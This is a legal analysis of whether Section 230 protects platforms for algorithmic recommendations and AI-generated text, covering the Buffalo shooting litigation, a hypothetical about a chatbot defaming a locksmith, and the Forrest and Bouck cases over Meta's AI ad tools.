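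Berzon's rule is simpler, but it requires courts to distinguish deciding whether to publish a post from deciding whether to promote it. At TheDirty, Nik Richie did both at once when he picked the day's submissions. On a service with millions of posts, a post that the feed shows to nobody is hardly published. A court applying her rule would have to decide whether choosing posts for a feed is more like Richie's choice or Katzmann's telephone call.

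For now, judges in the Ninth Circuit must follow *Dyroff*. In its November 2026 ruling on Instagram, the Ninth Circuit rejected the plaintiff's argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*.

### The Buffalo shooting: the 2025 ruling

New York's courts have considered the own-speech argument in a case with facts much like those of *M.P. v. Meta*. On 14 May 2022 a white teenager shot and killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a grocery store in Buffalo. He believed in the Great Replacement Theory, which holds that others are deliberately replacing white populations. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord, Amazon and other companies, alleging that recommendation algorithms had fed him racist material and that features such as badges and streaks had addicted him to the platforms. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claims.

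In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division, an intermediate appeals court, reversed by three votes to two. Justice Stephen Lindley followed *Force* and *M.P.* and rejected *Anderson*, which he described as the only appellate authority on the plaintiffs' side. He wrote that if recommending a post turned it into first-party content, Facebook, YouTube and other companies would be liable for every defamatory statement on their platforms, which would bring back *Stratton Oakmont*.

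Lindley's objection works only against the broad version of *Anderson*, in which recommending a post makes its content the platform's own speech. In the narrow version, only the recommendation itself is the platform's speech, and a message such as "you may like this" is not defamatory.

He then argued that the plaintiffs would lose even if *Anderson* were right, because under *Moody* the First Amendment would protect the recommendations if they were the companies' own speech. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. TikTok had not raised the First Amendment in *Anderson*, but the companies in the Buffalo case had. Lindley conceded that the relevant part of *Moody* was not binding, but he was unwilling to ignore the views of so many Supreme Court justices. He also found that the complaints did not describe the kind of feed the Supreme Court had left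 open in *Moody*, because they alleged that the companies chose material for the gunman to keep him engaged. That is a generous reading of *Moody*, since a feed that only follows what users do can fairly be described as choosing whatever will keep them engaged.

*New York Court Blocks Suit Against Social Media Giants* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports the majority's conclusion that the companies could be protected by both Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that "[u]nder no circumstances are they protected by neither." This is too strong, because the First Amendment does not protect everything a company says for itself. A company that writes a defamatory sentence can lose a defamation case, so proving that the words are the company's own can help a plaintiff. The majority's argument worked in the Buffalo case because the plaintiffs had conceded that the racist posts were constitutionally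 protected.

The majority also left out a third possibility, that recommending is the company's own conduct and neither publishing nor expression, as Katzmann and Matey thought. The two dissenters, identified as Justices Bannister and Nowak in the New York Appellate Division's *Jones v. Mean LLC* (2025), took a similar view. They argued that the plaintiffs were not suing over anyone's content, so neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment applied.

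The law firm Cahill wrote in *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) that the ruling added to a growing list of courts that disagree with *Anderson*.

### The Buffalo shooting: New York's highest court

The plaintiffs appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The court's *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed the case for 15 September, with questions that included whether social media platforms are products. Supporters and critics of the companies filed briefs. *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes one that proposed a middle course. Platforms would keep their immunity for recommendations unless the algorithm contributed something beyond amplification. This rule is close to the material contribution test, and it would probably have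 protected the companies from a claim based on ranking alone.

The court ruled four to three for the companies on 23 November 2026, without settling whether Section 230 protects recommendations. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes the split as 3-1-3. The unsigned majority opinion is six paragraphs long.

The majority upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints never specified which features of those services were addictive. It dismissed the claims against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged proximate cause, meaning that the harm followed closely and foreseeably enough from the defendants' conduct. The majority found the gunman's acts "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". A footnote limited this conclusion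 to cases in which the addictive features harmed the person who hurt the plaintiffs rather than the plaintiffs themselves.

Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote against the plaintiffs. According to Goldman, she agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". So four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. But Halligan thought the shooting was too carefully planned and too violent to be a foreseeable result of platform design, and she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. She also noted that the plaintiffs treated the racist content as a necessary link in the causal chain.

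Halligan was openly undecided on Section 230. The Court of Appeals had adopted the "traditional editorial functions" test in a 2011 defamation case, *Shiamili v. Real Estate Group of New York*. Halligan wrote that this test "does little to answer" whether modern platforms' conduct is such a function.

Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who would have let the claims against the larger platforms go forward. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the dissenters cited the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict". Goldman guesses that Rivera's long opinion began as the majority opinion and that Halligan changed sides. The highest court has not endorsed Lindley's reading of Section 230 or his argument that the companies win either way.

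### The price of calling a feed speech

In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell explains that the more a feed counts as the platform's own content, the weaker the platform's claim to Section 230 immunity and the stronger its claim to First Amendment protection. If a company challenges a state law by arguing that its feed is expression, it gives plaintiffs in later cases a premise they need to defeat its Section 230 defense.

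States and plaintiffs have the opposite problem. In August 2026 a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law that bars companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that software predicting what users will find "interesting" is not protected speech. If other courts agree, companies will lose a constitutional defence for the most common kind of feed. But plaintiffs will also lose *Anderson*'s route around Section 230, which depends on the feed being the platform's own expression. They would have to argue, as Katzmann and Matey do, that recommending is conduct Section 230 does not cover.

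Claims about design features avoid much of this, because they do not depend on who is speaking. Massachusetts's highest court ruled against Meta in 2026 in a case of this type, and Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling. In the Buffalo case, TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* that autoplay and infinite scroll are also editorial decisions, because they are ways of displaying what users post. That argument is weak, because autoplay starts the next video whatever it is, and a company could switch it off without changing its decisions about any post.

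## Whether text written by a language model is "provided by another"

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT composes the sentences it displays, whereas a recommendation algorithm delivers posts that other people wrote. If one of the chatbot's sentences is defamatory, the company meets the third condition of Section 230 only if someone else provided the information in it. That could be the people whose writing the company used to build the system, the owners of any web pages the chatbot consulted, or the user who typed the question.

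### How a language model produces a sentence

Developers collect text that other people wrote. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, list web crawls, court opinions and books from file-sharing networks among the sources. There is too much text for anyone to read, so developers filter it in bulk. They then run a program that predicts each next word from the words before it and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more probable next time. The finished model consists of those numbers rather than the documents, though it can reproduce some passages word for word, mostly ones that appeared often in the training text.

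At this stage the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests paired with good answers, often written by paid contractors. They may also ask people to rate the model's own answers and adjust the model to favor the kinds of answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, they write standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and many filter the answers before users see them.

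The user then types a request, called a prompt. Some systems also search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model uses all this material to calculate a probability for every word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Suppose a user asks about Tom Hale, an imaginary locksmith whom the training text hardly mentions, and the software has so far written "In 2019, Hale was". The model might give "licensed" a probability of 0.5 and "convicted" a probability of 0.2. After "convicted" it might give "of" 0.9, and after that "theft" 0.4. The chance that the software writes "convicted of theft" is

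0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.072

or about one in fourteen. If the software always picked the most probable word, it would write "licensed". But that method tends to produce repetitive text, so most systems pick partly at random. Two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and one of them may read about a theft that never happened.

ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that a court had found Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the 2023 article, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, and the 2023 article suggests that the model associated Lemley's name with the subject and then with the offence. Leading questions make such errors more likely. If someone asks a model that has had only the first stage of training what a person was accused of, the most plausible continuation is an accusation.

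No writer of the training text supplied the statement that Hale is a thief, and neither did the developer or the user. The writers supplied the language and whatever patterns link locksmiths to theft. The developer chose the texts, paid for the sample answers, wrote the instructions and decided how the software picks words. The user supplied a question.

### The argument for protection

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, published the best-known defence in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Combined with a point about the statute's definitions that other defenders make, the argument runs as follows:

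1. A company that runs a chatbot provides an interactive computer service.
2. Everything in the chatbot's answer comes from other people, namely the writers of the training text and the user.
3. The software turns their material into an answer by general criteria that do not favour unlawful content.
4. Courts have treated the results of such computation as third-party content.
5. Congress expected protected services to "analyze" and "digest" content.

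Few people dispute that a generative AI system can be an "interactive computer service". Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, thinks many such systems qualify, especially those built on Internet data. Henderson and colleagues note a possible exception for a model that runs entirely on the user's own device, because the statute's definition requires a service that lets multiple users reach a server. A developer could probably meet that requirement by having the program fetch the time from a server.

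The second premise is mostly true of the training data, although it overlooks the answers that developers buy from contractors. Miers wrote that the output is "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web". But an accusation is itself information. If no page contained the claim that Hale is a thief, other people's use of the same words does not show that any of them provided the claim.

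To support the third premise, Miers compared ChatGPT to the "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com, since both offer a blank space and neither asks for anything unlawful. The comparison works for what the user types. But Roommates.com published its subscribers' comments as written, whereas the plaintiff in a chatbot case is suing over the answer the chatbot generated. Applying the same general criteria to every request does not settle who wrote that answer, because those criteria can still produce a false sentence that nobody supplied.

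The fourth premise relies on *O'Kroley*, which protected Google's snippets, and *Obado*, which protected search results and suggested searches. *Kimzey*, which Miers quoted for the material contribution test, also helps the argument with its treatment of Yelp's star rating. These rulings show that software can process third-party content without becoming its author, but in each case the court thought the harmful part had come from someone else.

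The fifth premise is a problem for critics. At the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh told Schnapper, the plaintiffs' lawyer, that courts do not usually read a statute to defeat itself, as they would if the operations that make a website a service also removed its protection. According to the Supreme Court transcript, Schnapper replied that the list containing "digest" defines only access software providers. He meant the companies that gave customers diskettes in 1996, and said YouTube was not one of them. That reply would be weaker against a chatbot company, whose main product is software that analyses text.

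"Translate" may be the word on the list that helps chatbot companies most. An English translation of a Spanish review may share no words with the original, yet Congress plainly expected protected services to translate. So new wording alone can't make a service the content provider. But a translation should keep the original's meaning. Software that turned "the court acquitted him" into "the court convicted him" would add the accusation itself, as the editor in the *Roommates.com* example did by deleting "not".

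Miers gave a better argument in a comment beneath the article. A reader had asked what would happen if a model reached a conclusion that appeared nowhere on the Internet. Miers conceded that the argument from remixing "isn't the strongest" and said the strongest was that the user who writes the query creates the content. The reader answered that the prompt would then be like the number that starts a random number generator. That comparison is fair for an innocent question about a locksmith, which sets off the answer but contains no accusation, and poor for a prompt that dictates the accusation.

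Some also argue for immunity on policy grounds. Users can ask a chatbot for anything, so a developer has to guard against every harmful request, and Miers feared that plaintiffs would bait chatbots into unlawful answers so they could sue. Small developers could not afford the litigation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, law professor Eugene Volokh, who opposes protection under the current statute, thinks the best case for immunity may be that a chatbot gives researchers a useful tentative start. Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* argues against a shield because it would leave everyone else to pay for the harm done by a barely tested technology.

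The fear that people will bait chatbots into producing text they can sue over seems exaggerated, at least for defamation. A man who coaxes a chatbot into libelling him, and is the only person to read the result, has suffered no harm to his reputation. The concern about cost is more serious, but it is a reason for Congress to create a new protection and does not show that someone else provided the text.

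### The argument against protection

Volokh makes the opposing argument in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Section 230 generally protects a blogger who copies a libel from another site. It does not protect a blogger who arranges single words from many sites into a new libel, even though every word came from someone else. Volokh argues that an AI company is in the second blogger's position when its program makes a damaging accusation out of text that contained none, because the company has materially contributed to what makes the statement unlawful.

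This argument depends on meaning rather than wording, so the point about translation does not refute it. Volokh accepts that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarises its sources, a distinction he takes from the law professor Derek Bambauer.

He adds that Section 230 normally leaves the injured person able to sue the original author, but that if it also covered libels composed by a program, there would be no one to sue. In practice, victims often cannot recover money from the author of an ordinary post either, because the author may be anonymous or have no money. But the statute protects a service only from liability for information from another provider, so the absence of any other provider is also a problem for the company's defence.

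Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the other provider and notes that this could leave a gap in liability. The statutory definition covers a "person or entity", and a program that a company built and runs is hard to describe as an entity separate from the company. If it were one, any company could escape responsibility for a statement by having its own software write it.

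Justice Gorsuch's remarks at the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023 are the closest the Supreme Court has come to the subject. He told Schnapper that artificial intelligence already "generates poetry" and "polemics", that such content goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it is not protected. But he then said "let's assume that's right" and asked what would follow for YouTube's recommendations. He was testing an argument about neutral tools, and no party had raised the status of chatbots. His remarks are useful mainly as a reading of the statute, in which "digest" covers some processing but not all generation.

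The law's two sponsors agree with him. Cox told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that if ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reports that Wyden took the same view, to the surprise of its author, who had found Miers convincing. In McCarty Carino's (2023) interview, *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, Cox discussed a case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He said that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that".

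These statements deserve the same caution as the brief that Cox and Wyden filed in *Gonzalez*, but they are evidence against the claim that the sponsors' support for protecting algorithms extends to chatbots. Although both men defended software that curates other people's posts, they declined to defend software that generates its own text.

Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, argued that a chatbot company is a co-creator of the output, according to Miers, who debated him on a Lawfare podcast. The statute's definition of a content provider covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating or developing the content, so the user's contribution to an answer does not protect the company if the company contributed the unlawful element.

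Miers has since changed her position. As a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Brown that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but express their developers' editorial framing, which makes providers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. Her new conclusion is sounder than her reasoning, because editorial choices, such as those made in curating a feed, do not make a company the author of other people's words. Volokh's reason is better because it identifies who added the harmful claim.

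Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 is unlikely to protect a model that writes freely from its training, and more likely to protect one restricted to quoting. A system that retrieves pages and paraphrases them falls in between. Distinguishing between types of system is the most useful approach because courts decide item by item. Still, the type of system gives only a rough prediction, since the same chatbot can quote one sentence and invent the next.

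### Five answers about one locksmith

Suppose forty people have reviewed Tom Hale's firm on a public website, and a chatbot that can search the web answers a question about him. Hale sues the chatbot company for defamation over a statement in the answer. The first two conditions for Section 230 immunity are fairly easy to meet, because the company runs an online service and Hale wants to hold it liable for publishing the statement. The remaining question is whether someone else provided the statement.

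If a chatbot displays a false claim from a customer's review, such as "He quoted me $40 and charged me $190", in quotation marks with a link, the company that runs it should keep its Section 230 protection, as Google did in *O'Kroley*, because the customer wrote the accusation and the software copied it.

The quotation marks alone don't prove that someone else wrote the words, because language models also make up quotations and their sources. A real quotation can mislead too. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that could only copy text. When asked what to do during a seizure, it copied the part of a medical page that listed what not to do. The words came from the page, but the system turned them into dangerous advice. The company would also have a weaker defence if it had quoted a private e-mail, because under *Batzel* it matters whether the author sent the words for publication.

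**It summarises all forty reviews faithfully.** The chatbot writes that twelve of the forty reviewers complain of overcharging and that most of the others praise Hale's speed. If all twelve complaints are lies planted by a competitor, the summary harms Hale only because of those lies. The same summary would have been accurate if the reviews had been honest. It is therefore similar to Yelp's average, and Volokh's concession about accurate summaries supports the comparison.

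The summary's status is in doubt because its words are the chatbot's own. At the *Gonzalez* argument, Malcolm Stewart, for the government, said that YouTube would be liable if it circulated a video with its own blurb stating that the video showed John Smith to be a murderer, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. A court that took this view might treat the chatbot's summary like that blurb. The company's best answer is that its summary reports what reviewers wrote and does not assert that they were right. It would face a greater risk of liability if the chatbot dropped the attribution and simply wrote "Hale overcharges his customers".

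Now suppose that only one of the forty reviewers complained about the price, and the chatbot writes that Hale is "known for overcharging". Even if that customer was telling the truth, one complaint in forty does not give a business a reputation. The chatbot added the general claim, which does much more damage than the review. The company should lose its Section 230 protection for that addition, as Public Data did at the pleading stage for its misleading summaries of criminal records.

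The company's best precedent is *Marshall's Locksmith*, which protected map pins that were more precise than the scammers' own claims. But Garland did not decide when derived information becomes the service's own. The company could also argue that the accusation of overcharging came from the reviewer and that the model only exaggerated it.

The chatbot writes that a court convicted Hale of theft in 2019, though no review mentions a crime. No one else provided the invented conviction, and it is what makes the statement unlawful. Section 230 should not protect the company, just as Garland thought it would not protect invented addresses.

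The company would hope to find a web page that had falsely reported the conviction. If the chatbot had repeated that report, the case would resemble the quotation or the faithful summary. A true report about a different Tom Hale would not help, because the software would have attached it to the wrong man. Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the company would have to prove where the claim came from, and the model's internal numbers do not record which document led to which sentence. This is less of a problem when the system retrieved pages for the answer, because the company can keep a record of them.

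**The chatbot repeats what the user told it to write.** A rival asks for a review stating that Hale stole a customer's ring, and posts the result. The rival supplied the accusation, and the chatbot only put it into sentences. Here Miers's argument about the user succeeds, and the company is probably protected. Hale might not have a claim against the company anyway, because the chatbot showed the lie only to the rival, who had made it up and then published it.

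The result could change if the chatbot added a police report and a weeping grandmother that the rival had not mentioned, because the company would then have supplied part of the lie. It could also change if the rival asked only for "something damaging about Hale" and left the choice of crime to the software. The company also has a problem if a user asks the chatbot to disguise unlawful content. According to the Cato Institute, courts eventually denied protection to Backpage, a classified advertising site, because it had rewritten ads to hide their illegality.

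Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as some kind of co-creators, though Brown quotes him as calling that status "without clear legal precedent". Miers thinks it is hard to justify liability when a company has installed reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. Under the material contribution test, safeguards do not change who supplied the accusation, though Miers's approach may be a good rule for deciding whether the company was careless.

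| What the chatbot does | Who supplied the harmful claim | Likely result under Section 230 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Quotes a review | The reviewer | Protected | The quotation may be invented, private or misleading out of context |
| (b) Summarises forty reviews faithfully | The reviewers | Probably protected | The words are new, and a court may treat them as the company's own statement |
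| (c) Turns one complaint into "known for overcharging" | The reviewer in part, the chatbot in part | Probably not protected for the exaggeration | Courts have not said how much exaggeration is material |
| (d) Invents a conviction | The chatbot | Not protected | The company may find a page that made the same claim |
| (e) Writes the falsehood the user dictated | The user | Probably protected | The chatbot may add damaging details |

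### Where the comparison with search and ratings breaks down

A chatbot resembles a search engine in that the software applies the same method to every user's request and nobody at the company chooses the answer. The resemblance is nearly complete when the chatbot quotes and links to sources. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that immunity often survives when AI works in this extractive way, but that chatbots also generate new text, which looks more like "authored speech".

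A search result links to its source, so a reader who doubts a snippet can open the page, and a person it defames can look for the author. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, may not come from any existing page, though it can still look well sourced because the software imitates the form of a news report. Henderson and colleagues point out that a link can make matters worse if it makes an invented claim appear to come from a respectable source.

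Ratings also differ from chatbot answers because an overall score always stays within the range of the customers' own ratings. A chatbot's account of forty reviews can be harsher than any of them. Hale's harshest reviewer accused him of overcharging, while the chatbot accused him of theft. The calculation behind the chatbot's answer is just as mechanical as Yelp's, but that does not settle whether the reviewers provided the accusation.

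Unlike a simple average, a chatbot's answer is also not fixed by what other people supplied, because the software picks words partly at random. The same training text, reviews and question can produce a true sentence one time and a libel the next. Other people's material was the same both times, so it cannot fully explain why only one answer was unlawful, and the company chose the method that allowed both.

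### Whether training choices or known errors matter

Henderson and colleagues think that human feedback makes the question of immunity less clear. A company that hires people to write and refine model answers begins to look like a publisher producing its own material, whereas ratings from ordinary users look more like third-party content. Companies therefore have an incentive to rely on user ratings, which give them a stronger claim to immunity, even though commissioned answers are technically safer. Users can corrupt a system that learns from them, as they did with Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016.

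The material contribution test should remove much of this worry, because training should count only when it is connected to what makes the answer unlawful. Paying a contractor to write a polite answer about baking does not make the company responsible for a lie about Hale that a user dictated. Miers accepted even in 2023 that a company would probably lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful responses, and a company that trained its chatbot to invent scandals about private people would be in a similar position.

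Most real cases would fall between those two. Suppose that raters prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance, and that training on their preferences makes the model more likely to guess about people it has little information on. The company has made false accusations more common without intending to. In *Doe 1 v. Meta*, general rewards for popular posts did not make Facebook a developer of hateful ones, but Facebook's users wrote those posts. When the chatbot writes the accusation itself, Hale does not need to rely on the training choices to show that it came from the company. Those choices would matter more to whether the company had been careless.

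Some defenders of AI companies describe training as expression. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) calls the choice of training data, tuning and guardrails "expressive speech decisions". A company that used this argument to seek First Amendment protection would risk weakening its Section 230 defence, as social media companies do when they call their feeds speech.

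The company that offers a model to the public may not be the one that built it. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a service hosting another developer's model probably has immunity even if the developer does not, because the developer is then the other provider. That seems right for a site that only gives access to the model. It is more doubtful for a review site that buys access to a model, instructs it to summarise reviews and publishes the summaries under its own name, because the site's instructions may have contributed to any mistake in them.

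Suppose, finally, that Hale writes to the company to say he has never been convicted of anything. Under *Zeran*, a warning does not remove protection from third-party content, so the company could keep quoting the false review after he complained. Section 230 did not protect the company for the invented conviction even before the warning, so Hale does not need the warning to overcome that defense. The warning may matter a great deal to the defamation claim itself, where courts ask whether the defendant was at fault. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* discusses that question.

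Justice Thomas and Judge Matey read Section 230 as leaving distributors liable for content they know is unlawful. On that reading, Hale's letter could also make the company liable for the quoted review and the faithful summary, because the company would then be knowingly passing on other people's lies.

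## How courts and lawmakers have handled AI-generated text so far

Since 2023, people have been suing over what chatbots wrote about them. Their cases had produced no ruling on Section 230 by August 2026, when the law firm Crowell still called it an "issue of first impression" whether the defence covers generative AI that evaluates, transforms or summarises content. The nearest rulings concern software that Meta offers to advertisers. Meta invoked Section 230 in those cases, so judges had to consider whether the company had helped to write the ads.

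### Forrest v. Meta

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned in 2019 that scammers were using his name and face in Facebook ads for cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. He sued in a California state court in 2021 and lost the following year, mainly because of Section 230. He then amended his complaint, and Meta moved the case to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where the same defence failed in *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024).

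Forrest alleged that the scammers supplied only "basic material" and that Meta's Ads Manager software determined what the finished ads looked like. The software could mix and match images, video, text and audio, and use generative AI to steer an ad towards the versions that people were more likely to click. Meta replied that the scammers had made the ads themselves. Judge P. Casey Pitts could not accept that on a motion to dismiss, because it contradicted the complaint. He left unresolved the factual dispute over whether Meta's tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the ads illegal.

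Judge Pitts conceded that Forrest "does not clearly allege how Meta's ad tools work". He found it enough that the tools affected the ads in a way that "could at least potentially contribute to their illegality". Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* argues that other judges would have required Forrest to specify what Meta had added.

The criticism is fair, because "potentially" is a very low bar. Resizing a photograph of Forrest adds nothing to a false endorsement, and neither does choosing which of the scammer's five pictures to show first. Even software that pairs the scammer's picture with the scammer's sentence is probably only assembling a lie the scammer intended. The generative tools are different, since they can supply words or images the scammer never provided. In *Calise*, which the Ninth Circuit decided earlier the same month,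 the plaintiffs complained that Meta recruited and trained dishonest advertisers. Forrest alleged that Meta changed the ads, which explains why he survived the motion and they mostly did not.

Only Meta's records could show which tools had changed which ads, and Meta had failed to keep some of those records. On 10 August 2026, Pitts sanctioned the company for what he called gross negligence. He wrote that any reasonable social media company would know that such data was "relevant (indeed, central) to the availability of Section 230 immunity". In a footnote, he acknowledged that Meta's lawyers may have believed until June 2024 that Section 230 would end the case before discovery, but wrote that this "belief was mistaken". The same day, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a service cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects a Section 230 defence.

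Where Meta's delivery records for an ad are incomplete, the court will presume that every alteration the software created for that ad appeared in the version people saw. Meta also may not fault Forrest for failing to prove things that the lost data could have shown. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) quotes Pitts calling one of Meta's explanations "simply not credible". The presumption helps Forrest show that the software altered the ads, but it does not settle whether a particular alteration was related to the false endorsement. Cropping a photograph, for example, would still not make Meta a developer of the false text beneath it.

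According to LatestLY, Forrest's lawyer Simon Clarke had also argued in the spring of 2026 that Section 230 was never meant to protect a company's own advertising business. This argument is much weaker because subsection (c)(1) covers "any information" that someone else provides, whether or not that person paid to publish it, and the Ninth Circuit protected Meta over paid advertisements in *Calise*.

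### Bouck v. Meta

In January 2025, people who clicked on certain investment ads on Facebook and Instagram ended up in WhatsApp groups, where supposed advisers urged them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The scammers' associates had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them to the people in the groups. The price rose from $5.32 on 21 January to $7.90 on 29 January, then fell to 15 cents once the market learned how many shares were on sale. The victims say they lost more than $300 million.

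The ads used the faces of well-known people, including Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank* and Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. In one, Subramanian appeared to offer free training that would produce returns of 30 to 40 per cent a day.

The victims sued Meta over three of its advertising tools, and Meta again invoked Section 230. Flexible Format selects the images and layout that Meta predicts will perform best and decides where each ad appears. Dynamic Creative recombines pictures, text, audio and buttons that the advertiser has uploaded. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new versions of the text and to change or add images. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used the tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

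Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on 24 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the case was stronger than Forrest's because these plaintiffs alleged that Meta had generated text and images, not just optimised an ad's appearance.

Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad asking people whether they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The software produced ads that asked this and also wrote new lines, including one that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg wrote that the reporter had not come up with this language and that "it was all Meta". He acknowledged that the software would not have written such lines without the scammers' inspiration, but he still considered them Meta's creation.

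Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything offensive in the ads. Seeborg answered that the plaintiffs alleged Meta had generated some of the false statements itself. If so, it did not matter that honest advertisers could use the same tool. He did not find that Meta had generated them. That remained a question of fact, because the Reuters test showed what the software could do, but nobody had yet established what it wrote for these scammers.

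*Bouck* is the closest authority on the last of the Hale examples, in which a rival dictates an accusation and the chatbot embellishes it. If a scammer asks for an ad promising 10 per cent a week, the scammer has supplied that promise, and Meta should not lose its protection for repeating it. But the phrase "proven system" implies a record of success that the request did not mention. Seeborg could have separated the promise from the implied record more carefully, but his reasoning depends on the implied record.

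Goldman suggests the decision could be read to mean that Section 230 covers a model's output only when it repeats material from its index or its user verbatim. That reading would also deny protection to a faithful summary or translation, and Seeborg did not need to go that far. He objected that some of the new words were themselves fraudulent. In the blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), Tushnet writes that the court reached its answer "relatively easily" and expects the ruling to worry company boards.

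The plaintiffs also claimed that Meta aided and abetted the fraud, which required them to show that Meta knew about it. Seeborg held that it might have. Meta said that its review of ads was largely automated and might miss violations, but Seeborg replied that Meta could not claim ignorance because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". He added that Meta may have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool for an ad featuring a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

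This part of the ruling concerns liability under California law, not Section 230, but it could matter a great deal to AI companies. If a prompt can give a company knowledge of what its user intends, every chatbot company constantly receives such notice. Goldman complains that Seeborg dealt only superficially with when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet objects that the reasoning penalises a company for reviewing ads with software when it could have reviewed none at all. Seeborg limited his point to ads that were "facially ridiculous", which partly answers this objection.

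### Winning on Section 230 and losing anyway

Meta then used the plaintiffs' success against them. On 11 June 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. That law bars large class actions that use state law to allege false statements in connection with buying or selling shares traded on national markets. To defeat Section 230, the plaintiffs needed Meta to have helped write the false statements. But if it had, their suit was about false statements by Meta that had led them to buy shares.

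The plaintiffs answered that the ads never mentioned China Liberal and had only led them into the WhatsApp groups. Seeborg held that this connection was enough, because the plaintiffs would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without the apparent endorsements.

That answer is hard to reconcile with his ruling in March. In June, the falsehood that mattered was that O'Leary, Subramanian and others were endorsing the groups. But the scammers chose those people, and the new language from the Reuters test contained no endorsement. A court deciding the facts would have had to decide whether Meta's software added to the false endorsement or only to the promises of wealth around it, and whether those promises were unlawful on their own. Because of the dismissal, no court will answer these questions in *Bouck* unless the plaintiffs bring the case back in a form that the securities law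 allows.

The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs may still try a federal securities claim, but Goldman doubts that they will because such a claim is much harder to plead. On 17 July 2026, another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits against Meta, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports appeals in two related cases, which appear to be these two. The Ninth Circuit could decide the appeals without mentioning Section 230.

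So *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on allegations, in a case that has since ended.

### AI that chooses but does not write

Seeborg ruled against the plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026) on the same day he ruled for the investors in *Bouck*. John Suddeth and the other plaintiffs were financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used in ads for Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that Meta's software had amplified the ads, not that its AI had written anything.

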